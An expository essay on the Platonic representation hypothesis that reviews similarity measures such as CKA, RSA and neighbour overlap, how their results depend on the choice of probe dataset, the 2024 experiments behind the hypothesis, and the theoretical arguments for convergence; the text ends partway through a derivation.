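# The Platonic representation hypothesis and how measured similarity depends on the probe dataset

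## Representations, similarity scores and probe datasets

The Platonic representation hypothesis concerns artificial neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions behind current image and language software. It holds that networks with different training data, training goals and kinds of input, such as pictures and text, are coming to organise that input in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, writing that such networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger networks, trained on more data and more varied tasks, recover more of the reality that produced them.

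Nobody can inspect a shared model of reality directly, so the evidence for one consists of similarity scores. A researcher runs a collection of inputs through two networks and computes one number for how alike the two networks arrange them. That collection is the probe dataset, and its members are items or stimuli. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that two vision models might arrange pictures of raccoons almost identically and pictures of sunflowers quite differently. If that happens often, a high score on one collection is partly due to the choice of collection, and evidence for a general convergence has to come from many collections. Most of the experiments that followed the 2024 paper test how far the measured convergence depends on the items.

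### From inputs to vectors

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each position in the output list belongs to one neuron, and its value for a given input is that neuron's activation. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of all that layer's activations, with one coordinate per neuron. Stacking the vectors for $n$ inputs gives a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use this definition in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

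Huh and colleagues define a representation differently, as a function $f$ that assigns a vector to every input of some kind. This difference matters because the hypothesis is about the function over every input the network might receive. A similarity score is computed from the matrix, which holds the function's values only at the $n$ points that somebody chose.

A model's vectors depend partly on its training objective, the quantity that training optimises. Ciernik and colleagues sort vision models into three groups by objective. Supervised models learn to predict class labels, such as those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Self-supervised models learn from images without labels, either by reconstructing missing parts of an image or by matching two views of the same image. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from images and captions together, so that a picture and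 its description get nearby vectors. Language models, which researchers use when comparing vision with text, learn to predict words.

The natural place to read off a representation varies across these models. For supervised models, Ciernik and colleagues typically use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They use the average-pooling layer for self-supervised models and the image encoder's output for image-text models.

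### Why two networks' coordinates do not line up

Suppose two networks each turn the same photograph into 768 numbers. Subtracting one list from the other isn't a useful comparison, because neuron 12 in the first network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the second. Even within a single network, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights into the next layer, changes the layer's vector but not the network's outputs. Nothing makes two networks that started from different random weights put the same feature in the same position. Their layers often differ in width too, in which case the lists can't be subtracted at all.

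So a useful score has to ignore some differences, at minimum the order of the neurons. It could also ignore all orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections of the whole cloud of vectors. These include reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between items. Invertible linear maps are a still broader class, since they can also stretch one direction and squash another. A reasonable argument for ignoring all of these is that if a map $A$ distorts one layer, the next layer can absorb the inverse $A^{-1}$ into its weights, and the network behaves as before.

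Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave two reasons why a similarity score should not ignore all invertible linear maps. The first applies when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items, such as 2,000 neurons and 1,000 items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent. Some invertible linear map then carries those vectors onto any other linearly independent set of the same size, so the score must be the same for every such representation, whatever the network has learned.

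The second reason Kornblith and colleagues give is empirical. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which the items spread out most. Distances between items depend mainly on those directions, so the distances are also similar across networks. A score that ignores stretching cannot distinguish two networks that agree in their main directions from two that agree only in minor ones. Kornblith and colleagues settled on scores that ignore rotation, reflection and overall scale, but no other linear transformations.

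Treating representations that differ only by a rotation as the same is a judgement that suits some cases better than others. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as one that runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these vectors would destroy the meanings of the axes.

### Comparing items with items

The way round the problem is to stop comparing coordinates. Within each network separately, compute how similar every item is to every other item, and then compare the two tables. If the similarity is an inner product (multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up), the table is the kernel matrix:

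$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the table, because it only reorders the terms of each sum. Rotating the whole space doesn't change it either, because rotation preserves inner products. The table is $n \times n$ regardless of the layer's width, so a layer of 384 neurons and a layer of 4,096 yield tables of the same shape.

Neuroscientists were the first to compare representations using tables of dissimilarities. The 2013 review *Representational geometry* explains that comparing activity patterns directly requires a mapping between the measurement points of two brain regions, or between single neurons and the units of a computer model, and that establishing this mapping generally takes a separate experiment. Comparing these tables requires no such mapping. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes the usual table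 as square and symmetric, with the stimuli in the same order along both sides and zeros on the diagonal, where each stimulus is compared with itself.

Kornblith and colleagues point out an identity that shows what the detour through items amounts to:

$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2$$

The left side multiplies the two kernel matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The right side is the sum of squared inner products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. Comparing items with items therefore also compares neurons with neurons, without requiring us to specify which neurons correspond.

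A drawback of indexing the table by items instead of neurons is that each entry describes only a pair of items from the probe dataset.

### CKA, RSA and the neighbour score

Three ways of comparing the tables recur throughout the literature on the hypothesis.

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the one Kornblith and colleagues introduced for networks. It begins with centring: from each neuron's activations, subtract that neuron's mean over the probe dataset. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the two networks' matrices after this step. Then

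$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. By the identity above, the numerator measures how well the two centred kernel matrices match entry by entry. The denominator removes their overall size. Read each matrix as one long list of numbers, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists: 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are orthogonal. It ignores rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift of the whole cloud, and it responds to uneven stretching. The items enter even into the centring, since the mean that one subtracts is a mean over them.

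Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from the neuroscience tradition. Choose a dissimilarity $\delta$ between vectors, fill a table $D$ with $\delta$ for every pair of items, and list the entries above the diagonal. There are $n(n-1)/2$ of them, or 523,776 for 1,024 items. The score is the rank correlation between the two networks' lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X), \mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big)$$

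Here $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number by its rank before correlating. RSA in this form measures how closely two networks agree on the order of item pairs from most to least alike, regardless of how large the dissimilarities are. Rotating a network's representations doesn't change the score if $\delta$ is Euclidean or cosine distance. It can change the score if $\delta$ is the popular correlation distance, which subtracts each vector's own mean across neurons, because a rotation can change that mean.

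The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score keeps least. For item $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and take the share they have in common. Averaged over items:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The neighbours come from a gallery, which in the basic version is the whole probe dataset apart from item $i$ itself. Distances matter only in determining which items are the $k$ nearest. The order of those neighbours and their exact distances make no difference, and neither do the distances of the other $n-k-1$ items, as long as none of them enters the top $k$.

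Neighbour-overlap scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the formulas can differ. Huh and colleagues' formula divides the overlap by $k$, although their own summary of metrics describes the score as intersection over union. Klabunde and colleagues give the Jaccard version, which divides the overlap by the size of the two neighbour sets' union. If two networks share 5 of 10 neighbours, dividing by $k$ gives 0.5, while the Jaccard version gives 5/15, or 0.33.

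CKA and RSA are global measures, because every pair of items contributes, including pairs with nothing to do with each other. The neighbour score is local. Huh and colleagues preferred it on the ground that a precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth getting right. The line between local and global is partly a matter of settings. CKA also works with other kernels, and one of them, the radial basis function kernel, has a bandwidth $\sigma$ that fixes how quickly similarity falls off with distance:

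$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When $\sigma$ is small, only close items contribute to CKA, so it becomes a local measure. Huh and colleagues instead make CKA local by restricting its sum to pairs that are neighbours in both networks. Their version becomes ordinary CKA as the number of neighbours, $k$, grows to include the whole dataset.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) divides the scores into three types instead of two, classifying CKA as spectral, RSA as geometric and the neighbour score as a neighbourhood measure. The two-way split is enough for most purposes, but it hides a difference between CKA, which uses the sizes of similarities, and rank-based RSA, which uses only their order. The paper also corrects each score for the agreement that two unrelated representations would show by chance.

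### Images on one side, captions on the other

All of this assumes that both networks receive the same inputs. A vision model cannot take in a sentence and a text-only language model cannot take in a photograph, so the cross-modal part of the hypothesis needs something more. Huh and colleagues use paired data: a list of images $x_i$, each with a caption $y_i$. The vision model gets the images, the language model gets the captions, and each produces its own kernel matrix:

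$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j)\rangle \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j)\rangle$$

Row 7 of the first table corresponds to the seventh photograph, and row 7 of the second table corresponds to its caption. Both tables are $n \times n$ and list the pairs in the same order, so every score above applies unchanged.

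A dataset might pair a photograph of a lighthouse with a caption. The vision model places the photograph near certain others, perhaps of towers and coastlines, and the language model places the caption near certain other captions. The neighbour score for this pair is the share of the nearest captions whose photographs are also among the nearest photographs. The score can be high even if neither model receives the other's kind of input in training or testing.

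Huh and colleagues took 1,024 such pairs from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images with their captions, and set $k = 10$. Much of the cross-modal evidence comes from this small set, called WIT-1024. At each layer of the vision models, they used the vector of the class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. For the language models, they averaged the vectors of all the word pieces in the caption. They did not know in advance at which depth two such different networks might agree, so they computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

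In this design, only the pairing connects the two tables. A photograph and its caption count as one item, no matter how much of the photograph the caption leaves out.

### The same two models on different items

A toy example shows how much the items can matter. Each item has a shape and a colour, both expressed as numbers. Model A encodes only the shape and model B only the colour, so each representation is a vector with one coordinate and the models share no features.

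We probe models A and B with four items whose (shape, colour) values are (0,0), (1,1), (4,4) and (5,5). Both models represent these items as 0, 1, 4 and 5, so the first two items are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the last two. The neighbour score with $k=1$ and linear CKA are both 1.

Another probe dataset contains the points (0,0), (1,5), (4,1) and (5,4). Model A again produces 0, 1, 4, 5, with the same neighbours as before. Model B produces 0, 5, 1, 4, which pairs the first item with the third and the second with the fourth. No item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour score is 0. For CKA, subtracting the mean of 2.5 from both lists gives (−2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5, −1.5, 1.5). Their inner product is 4, and each has an inner product of 17 with itself. With one coordinate per model, linear CKA is the squared correlation, $(4/17)^2 =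 16/289$, or about 0.055.

The scores diverge on a third set, which contains the four items of the second set and a copy of each with 100 added to both shape and colour. Every item's nearest neighbour is still inside its own group of four, where the models disagree as before, so the neighbour score stays at 0. CKA rises to 0.997 because both models now separate two distant groups, and that separation outweighs everything else. The table also includes RSA, with the absolute difference as the dissimilarity.

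| Items, as (shape, colour) | Neighbour score, $k=1$ | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,1), (4,4), (5,5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0), (1,5), (4,1), (5,4) | 0 | 0.055 | −0.36 |
| Second set, plus a copy shifted by 100 in both | 0 | 0.997 | 0.78 |

Only the items change from row to row, while the models stay the same. The first row is correct, because the two models arrange those four items identically. If shape and colour always went together in the world, nobody could tell the models apart by their arrangements. But it is a mistake to report "A and B have similarity 1" without naming the items, because the score depends on the probe dataset as well as the two models.

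Such an extreme case need not arise in practice, because real probe datasets have thousands of items and real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. But features often appear together in photographs, and captions fall into broad topics. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a given score comes from these regularities.

### What the experimenter has to choose

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) separates the decision of which inputs to include in a comparison from the decision of how to group them into the units whose distances are measured. Researchers easily conflate the two. The paper argues persuasively that such decisions go unnoticed because they are not entirely arbitrary. Researchers would report an arbitrary choice, but when circumstances narrow the options without settling the choice, they tend to mistake it for a property of the data. Five choices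 of this sort matter for the hypothesis.

The first choice in measuring similarity is which items to use. Some researchers now vary the items routinely. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 language models. It computes CKA separately on encyclopedia text, two collections of mathematics problems and a set of questions about truthfulness, citing Ciernik and colleagues' finding that similarity can change with the probe dataset.

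A kernel matrix for $n$ items has $n^2$ entries, so 10,000 items produce 100 million entries. Ciernik and colleagues report that a diverse subset of that size is enough to estimate linear CKA on a dataset as large as ImageNet. This result does not automatically extend to the neighbour score, because a larger gallery offers each item closer candidates, which can displace neighbours that two models shared in a smaller gallery.

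Experimenters have to choose how to pair the items only when they compare representations across modalities. They can lengthen the captions, give one image several captions, or use images and texts that correspond loosely or not at all.

Similarity scores also depend on how layers are compared. Taking the best of many layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues do, can give a very different score from averaging over them. In the study of 23 language models, the lowest similarity between any two models was 0.106 under a global average and 0.288 under an average of the best-aligned scores. Even at a fixed layer, networks that compute the same function can have different scores. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves, for a class of activation functions, that networks with identical outputs can differ in their similarity to a fixed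 reference. The range of possible scores widens as the network gets more neurons than it needs. In the limit, the bounds of this range depend on the activation function, the reference and the probe inputs, but not on the function the network computes.

The similarity score has received the most attention, though it may not deserve it. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tests the idea that networks more resistant to adversarial inputs have more similar representations. When the dataset was held at ImageNet, CKA and several other measures all showed this relation. For models trained on other datasets, the relation was no longer statistically significant, and the scores were substantially different. Because the training data changed in that comparison, it doesn't show how much of the shift would have occurred if only the probe items had changed.

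## The 2024 experiments that proposed the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues published the hypothesis as a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their central claim is that networks are coming to share one statistical model of reality, even when their training goals, their data and their kinds of input differ. They argue for it with a survey of earlier findings, two new experiments and a theoretical derivation.

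Huh and colleagues use "a statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate our data, or roughly, of which things happen together and how often. The sentence therefore contains two claims, that networks are becoming more alike and that they increasingly share a correct picture of the world. Two networks could become more alike by sharing the same mistakes, in which case only the first claim would hold. Both experiments compare networks only with other networks, not with the world, so they bear directly on the first claim only. The case for the second depends mostly on the derivation, which covers networks that learn which observations occur together in an idealised world.

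### Stitching, Rosetta neurons and the Anna Karenina scenario

Much of the survey concerns model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut AlexNet, an image classifier, after one of its convolutional layers and replaced the layers before the cut with the corresponding ones from another trained network. They joined the two parts with a single linear layer, fitted on ImageNet images to translate one network's features into the other's. If the hybrid still classifies well, the two networks carry similar information at that depth, in forms that a linear map can convert between.

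AlexNet on its own misclassifies 43% of the ImageNet validation images. The hybrids had these error rates:

| Cut after | Lower layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places (scenes) | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without the translating layer, the error was above 99%. Huh and colleagues take from this study the findings that networks trained on different image collections can align and that early layers are more interchangeable than late ones. The Places column supports the first finding well for the early layers but rather poorly for the fifth, where the hybrid's error is 22 points higher than AlexNet's. The test images and the images used to fit the translating layer all came from ImageNet, so the table doesn't show how the same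 hybrids would perform on scenes.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a stitching penalty. Let $A$ be a network with error $\mathcal{L}(A)$, let $A_{>\ell}$ be its layers above layer $\ell$, and let $r$ be the lower part of another network. The penalty is

$$\inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

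where $\mathcal{S}$ is a family of simple maps, such as linear ones. The penalty is the extra error that remains after fitting the best available translation $s$. It can be negative, which means that the borrowed layers are better than the originals.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test two extreme views of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces a network with its own incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Their results favour Anna Karenina. When they stitched self-supervised networks into a supervised network of the same architecture, the penalty stayed within about 5 percentage points. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. An untrained network produced a high penalty,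 especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was probably not doing the learning itself.

CKA gave a less clear answer for some of the same networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared a self-supervised and a supervised network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the stitching penalty was at most 3 points at any layer, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They attribute this partly to CKA counting features that the task never uses. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can ignore them. This is a fair defence of stitching, but the penalty reflects only what the chosen task needs, so two networks could differ in everything else without raising it.

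In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) looked for individual neurons in different models whose activations are positively correlated over many inputs, which they call Rosetta neurons. Their eight vision models included classifiers, self-supervised models, CLIP and three image generators. They produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through the other models, and correlated the activations across images and across positions within each image. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. About 50 shared concepts typically emerged, including body parts, object outlines and the colour red.

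Fifty is a small number for networks with thousands of neurons, so the networks could still differ a lot elsewhere. The result also depends on the images. Dravid and colleagues compiled separate concept dictionaries for particular image classes, such as the tench (a fish), and a neuron that responds to fins has little activity to correlate in pictures without fish.

Huh and colleagues also survey links between images and text, citing Merullo and colleagues (2022), who found that one linear projection from a vision model into a language model was enough for good image captioning. Huh and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the Anna Karenina scenario with the added claim that the representation successful networks share reflects the statistics of the real world.

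### Seventy-eight vision models on scene photographs

Stitching results show that particular networks are compatible. Huh and colleagues wanted to show that agreement between models increases with their capability, so they compared 78 vision models.

Seventeen of these are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They range in size from "tiny" to "giant". Some learned to classify ImageNet-21k images, others to fill in hidden patches (masked autoencoders), to match views of one image (DINO) or to match images with captions (CLIP). The other 61 are ResNets, a type of convolutional network. One has random weights, and the other 60 learned by contrastive training, which pulls together the vectors of two views of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Eleven of the 60 are ResNet-50s and 49 are smaller ResNet-18s. A few of the 60 learned from ImageNet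 or Places-365, and the rest from 56 other image collections, many of them synthetic.

Huh and colleagues measured each model's capability with VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representations, using at most 10,000 training images. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by performance and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, with $k = 10$ and 1,000 images from the validation set of Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. None of the VTAB datasets overlaps with Places-365, so capability and similarity were measured on different images.

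Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common. Huh and colleagues, echoing Tolstoy, wrote that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". In their map of the models, where distance is the negative logarithm of the similarity score, the capable models form a tight cluster and the weak ones are scattered.

The mix of models in the collection makes this result harder to interpret. Networks trained on synthetic images are probably common among the weak models, and large transformers trained on photographs are probably common among the strong ones. If so, the strong models share an architecture and a type of training image as well as their ability, and grouping models by VTAB performance can't separate the effects of these three factors.

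The probe images are also photographs, which raises a related problem. A network trained only on synthetic images may arrange photographs arbitrarily, and its representations might match those of similar networks more closely on synthetic images. Running the same 78 models on a synthetic probe dataset would have tested this.

### Language models and vision models on WIT-1024

The better-known experiment compared language models with vision models on WIT-1024. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes: ImageNet-21K classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), CLIP, and CLIP after further training on ImageNet-12K classification. Huh and colleagues downloaded all of these models already trained.

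Huh and colleagues represented each caption by averaging the vectors of its word pieces. They also tried using only the last word piece's vector, since these models read from left to right and only the last position has access to the full caption, but this gave no strong signal of alignment. Placing the caption inside a prompt about an image and taking the prompt's last vector showed a similar trend to averaging, with slightly lower scores. The cross-modal result therefore depends at least partly on how the caption's vector is obtained.

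Two adjustments to the vectors came before the search for neighbours. Transformers tend to have a few coordinates with extremely large values, which can dominate every distance, so Huh and colleagues clipped values above the 95th percentile. They also scaled each vector to length 1. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\langle u, v \rangle$$

so the items at the smallest distance are also the items with the largest inner product.

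The 2024 experiments used the best score over all pairs of layers, a method taken from Brain-Score, a benchmark for comparing networks with brain recordings. They also tested concatenated features. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 pairs of layers. Larger models usually have more layers and therefore more pairs, which alone can raise the maximum score. The raw scores don't show how much of the trend this accounts for.

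The horizontal axis of the main plot shows how well the language model predicts text, measured as 1 minus bits per byte on 4 million tokens (word pieces) of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Bits per byte is the model's total prediction error divided by the length of the text in bytes, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. The scores reached about 0.16, which means that on average between one and two of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its image. Two unrelated models would score about $10/1023$, or 0.01, at any one pair of layers. The agreement is therefore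 well above chance, but the models are still far from arranging the data in the same way.

CLIP models had higher scores than the other vision models, as expected, since CLIP learns from captions. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that vision and language converge independently. The scores of masked autoencoders and DINOv2 are stronger evidence, because neither learned from text or labels. CLIP's alignment with language models fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification, so further training on a narrower objective can undo some of the agreement that a broader one produced.

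Huh and colleagues also tested whether language models that align more closely with vision models do better on language tasks. They added newer models from the OLMo, LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral families, and plotted each language model's alignment with DINOv2 against its results on two benchmarks. Performance on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, rose linearly with alignment. Performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, stayed low over much of the alignment range and then rose steeply.

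They argue that this supports the hypothesis because a more accurate representation of reality should help with downstream tasks. This result seems to me the weakest.

Language models that predict text well also tend to do well on benchmarks, and the previous plot had shown that they align better with vision. Any two quantities that both rise with general ability will correlate. A comparison of models that predict text equally well but differ in alignment would be more informative.

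### The weaker trend under CKA

Huh and colleagues report that they started with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. Because of that result and their doubts about scoring unrelated items, they switched to the neighbour score.

In their appendix, they examine the difference with CKNNA, their local version of CKA. When $k$ was near 1,000, where CKNNA hardly differs from ordinary CKA, the trend across language models was inconclusive. As they lowered $k$, the trend became clearer and more consistent across vision models. The plot shows changes relative to the smallest model, divided by the standard deviation, so it shows how regular the increase is but not how large.

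The choice of score mattered less among the 78 vision models than across modalities. Huh and colleagues compared CKA and several other measures, including stricter neighbour scores that account for the order of the neighbours, and found that most of them ranked the vision models' similarities in much the same way. Across modalities, the results varied with the score and with the vision model's training task. These findings are compatible because the vision models range from a random network to a very large transformer, and differences that large show up in almost any score, whereas the cross-modal trend is only a few hundredths.

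Switching scores after a weak first result calls for some caution, although Huh and colleagues are open about it and their argument for local scores is reasonable. The larger issue is that the experiments support only a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which better models increasingly agree about which items are closest to each other. Their project page uses a stricter standard, counting two representations as the same if their kernels are the same for corresponding inputs, including the entries for unrelated items.

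### What the paper concedes

Huh and colleagues don't claim to know whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is mostly noise or consists of major differences that still need an explanation.

They also accept that images and text carry different information. For example, a description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a picture. They suggest a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which the information that two inputs share limits how closely their representations can align. In a preliminary test, longer captions gave higher alignment scores.

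Some fields have not yet shown comparable convergence. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives the example of robotics, where expensive and slow hardware limits the amount and variety of training data. It also lists narrow systems as a likely exception, because a program that predicts protein structures may have little use for the features that help a car stay in its lane.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concedes that researchers' choices could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Many researchers aim for systems that reason like humans, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. A similarity score measures only how much two networks agree, so it can't show whether they agree because of these choices or because they are converging on reality.

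The paper does not list its reliance on single probe datasets among these limitations. The trend among vision models comes from 1,000 scene photographs, while the trend across modalities and the alignment scores in the HellaSwag and GSM8K plots come from 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The appendix varies the score, the number of neighbours and the batch size, but it doesn't repeat either trend on a different kind of image. The caption-length test used another dataset, but only to change the captions, not to check whether better models still agree more. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that cross-modal alignment degrades substantially when the probe dataset grows from about a thousand items to millions.

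## The theoretical argument for convergence and its assumptions

Huh and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for why two networks' representations should agree. They describe three pressures in training that could push networks towards a common representation, and they derive what that representation would be in a simplified world. The argument from training pressures is informal and the derivation is exact, but both depend heavily on their assumptions.

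### Many tasks and larger networks

One argument for convergence is that each task a network has to solve rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Huh and colleagues treat common training objectives, such as predicting the next word, as large collections of tasks. They predict that more general networks will have more similar representations.

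Let $S_i$ be the set of representations that are good enough for task $i$. The representations that are good enough for all $N$ tasks form the intersection $S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_N$. Adding a task can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set need not shrink to a single representation. An invertible linear map of a layer can change the distances between items, but later weights can undo the map, so the network can still give the same answers on every task. More tasks can therefore determine what information the vectors must contain without determining the distances between items, which the similarity scores depend on.

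Capacity is one pressure toward convergence, because a larger network can compute more functions and so has a better chance of reaching the best representation. Large networks should therefore end up more alike than small ones, even with different architectures. This argument explicitly assumes that a globally optimal representation exists, and it also requires that there be only one. If many representations are equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, so greater capacity need not make networks more alike.

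The evidence for the capacity argument is mixed. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for one class of models, that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely dissimilar representations. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well. On synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar representations. Greater capacity may well make representations more similar in practice, but a good fit doesn't guarantee similarity.

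### Which solution counts as simplest

Huh and colleagues accept that networks with the same outputs can differ internally. They propose that a bias towards simple solutions selects among these networks, and they expect the bias to be stronger in larger ones. It could come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, or from the training process itself. The bias could select a single solution, but only if "simplest" has a single meaning.

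*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), studied this in a network small enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, so its output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and its hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. They worked out every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible. In a task about placing items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that made the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant without changing any output.

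They then looked for the simplest solutions under two definitions, where $X$ holds all the inputs:

$$\min \; \lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min \; \lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

The left-hand version keeps the weights small, while the right-hand version keeps the hidden activations and the output weights small. Each gives a unique kernel matrix, but the two matrices generally differ. In the hierarchy task, keeping activations small gave a matrix that reflected the hierarchy, while keeping weights small gave one that mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the random input vectors.

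This difference matters for convergence across modalities. Suppose that captions were images with their coordinates scrambled by an invertible matrix. Braun and colleagues' formulas imply that keeping activations small would give the same kernel matrix for both, whereas keeping weights small generally would not. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't enough to make vision and language models agree, because the result depends on which quantity is kept small.

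Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found a preference that does work in a similar setting. They analysed deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible layers, and trained two of them on differently scrambled versions of the same inputs. Most of the best-fitting solutions do not align. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights on small random batches, behaves approximately as if it were minimising

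$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Among equally good solutions, the extra term favours those with small gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solutions it selects all have the same kernel up to scale, at every layer of both networks.

Ziyin and Chuang say that none of the three pressures explains this result, since the competing solutions compute the same function and so are equally simple. This depends partly on the definition of simplicity, because a preference for small gradients could also be called a simplicity bias. The conditions that break the alignment are more informative. Weight decay breaks it, although Huh and colleagues list weight decay as a possible source of convergence. Giving the two networks differently transformed labels also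 breaks it, which is awkward for a hypothesis about networks with different objectives. However, Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by experiment.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The pressures leave open what networks would converge to. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate, and stress that other assumptions could lead to others.

Their world is a sequence of discrete events $z_1, \dots, z_T$. An observation turns each event into something like a picture or a word. It is deterministic, so the same event always gives the same observation, and bijective, so different events give different observations and nothing gets lost. For two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$, the co-occurrence probability measures how often they appear within some time window of each other:

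$$P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b) \;\propto \sum_{|t-t'|\le T_{\text{window}}} \mathbb{P}(X_t=x_a,\, X_{t'}=x_b)$$

The learner is contrastive. It receives pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which come from the same window, from negative pairs, whose members come independently from anywhere in the sequence. If a share $p$ of the pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

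$$\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid x_a,x_b)}{P(\text{neg}\mid x_a,x_b)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}$$

The learner uses the inner product of its two vectors as its estimate of the logarithm of these odds, and the usual training loss is lowest when the estimate is exact. Taking logarithms,

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \underbrace{\log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b)} + c, \qquad c=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

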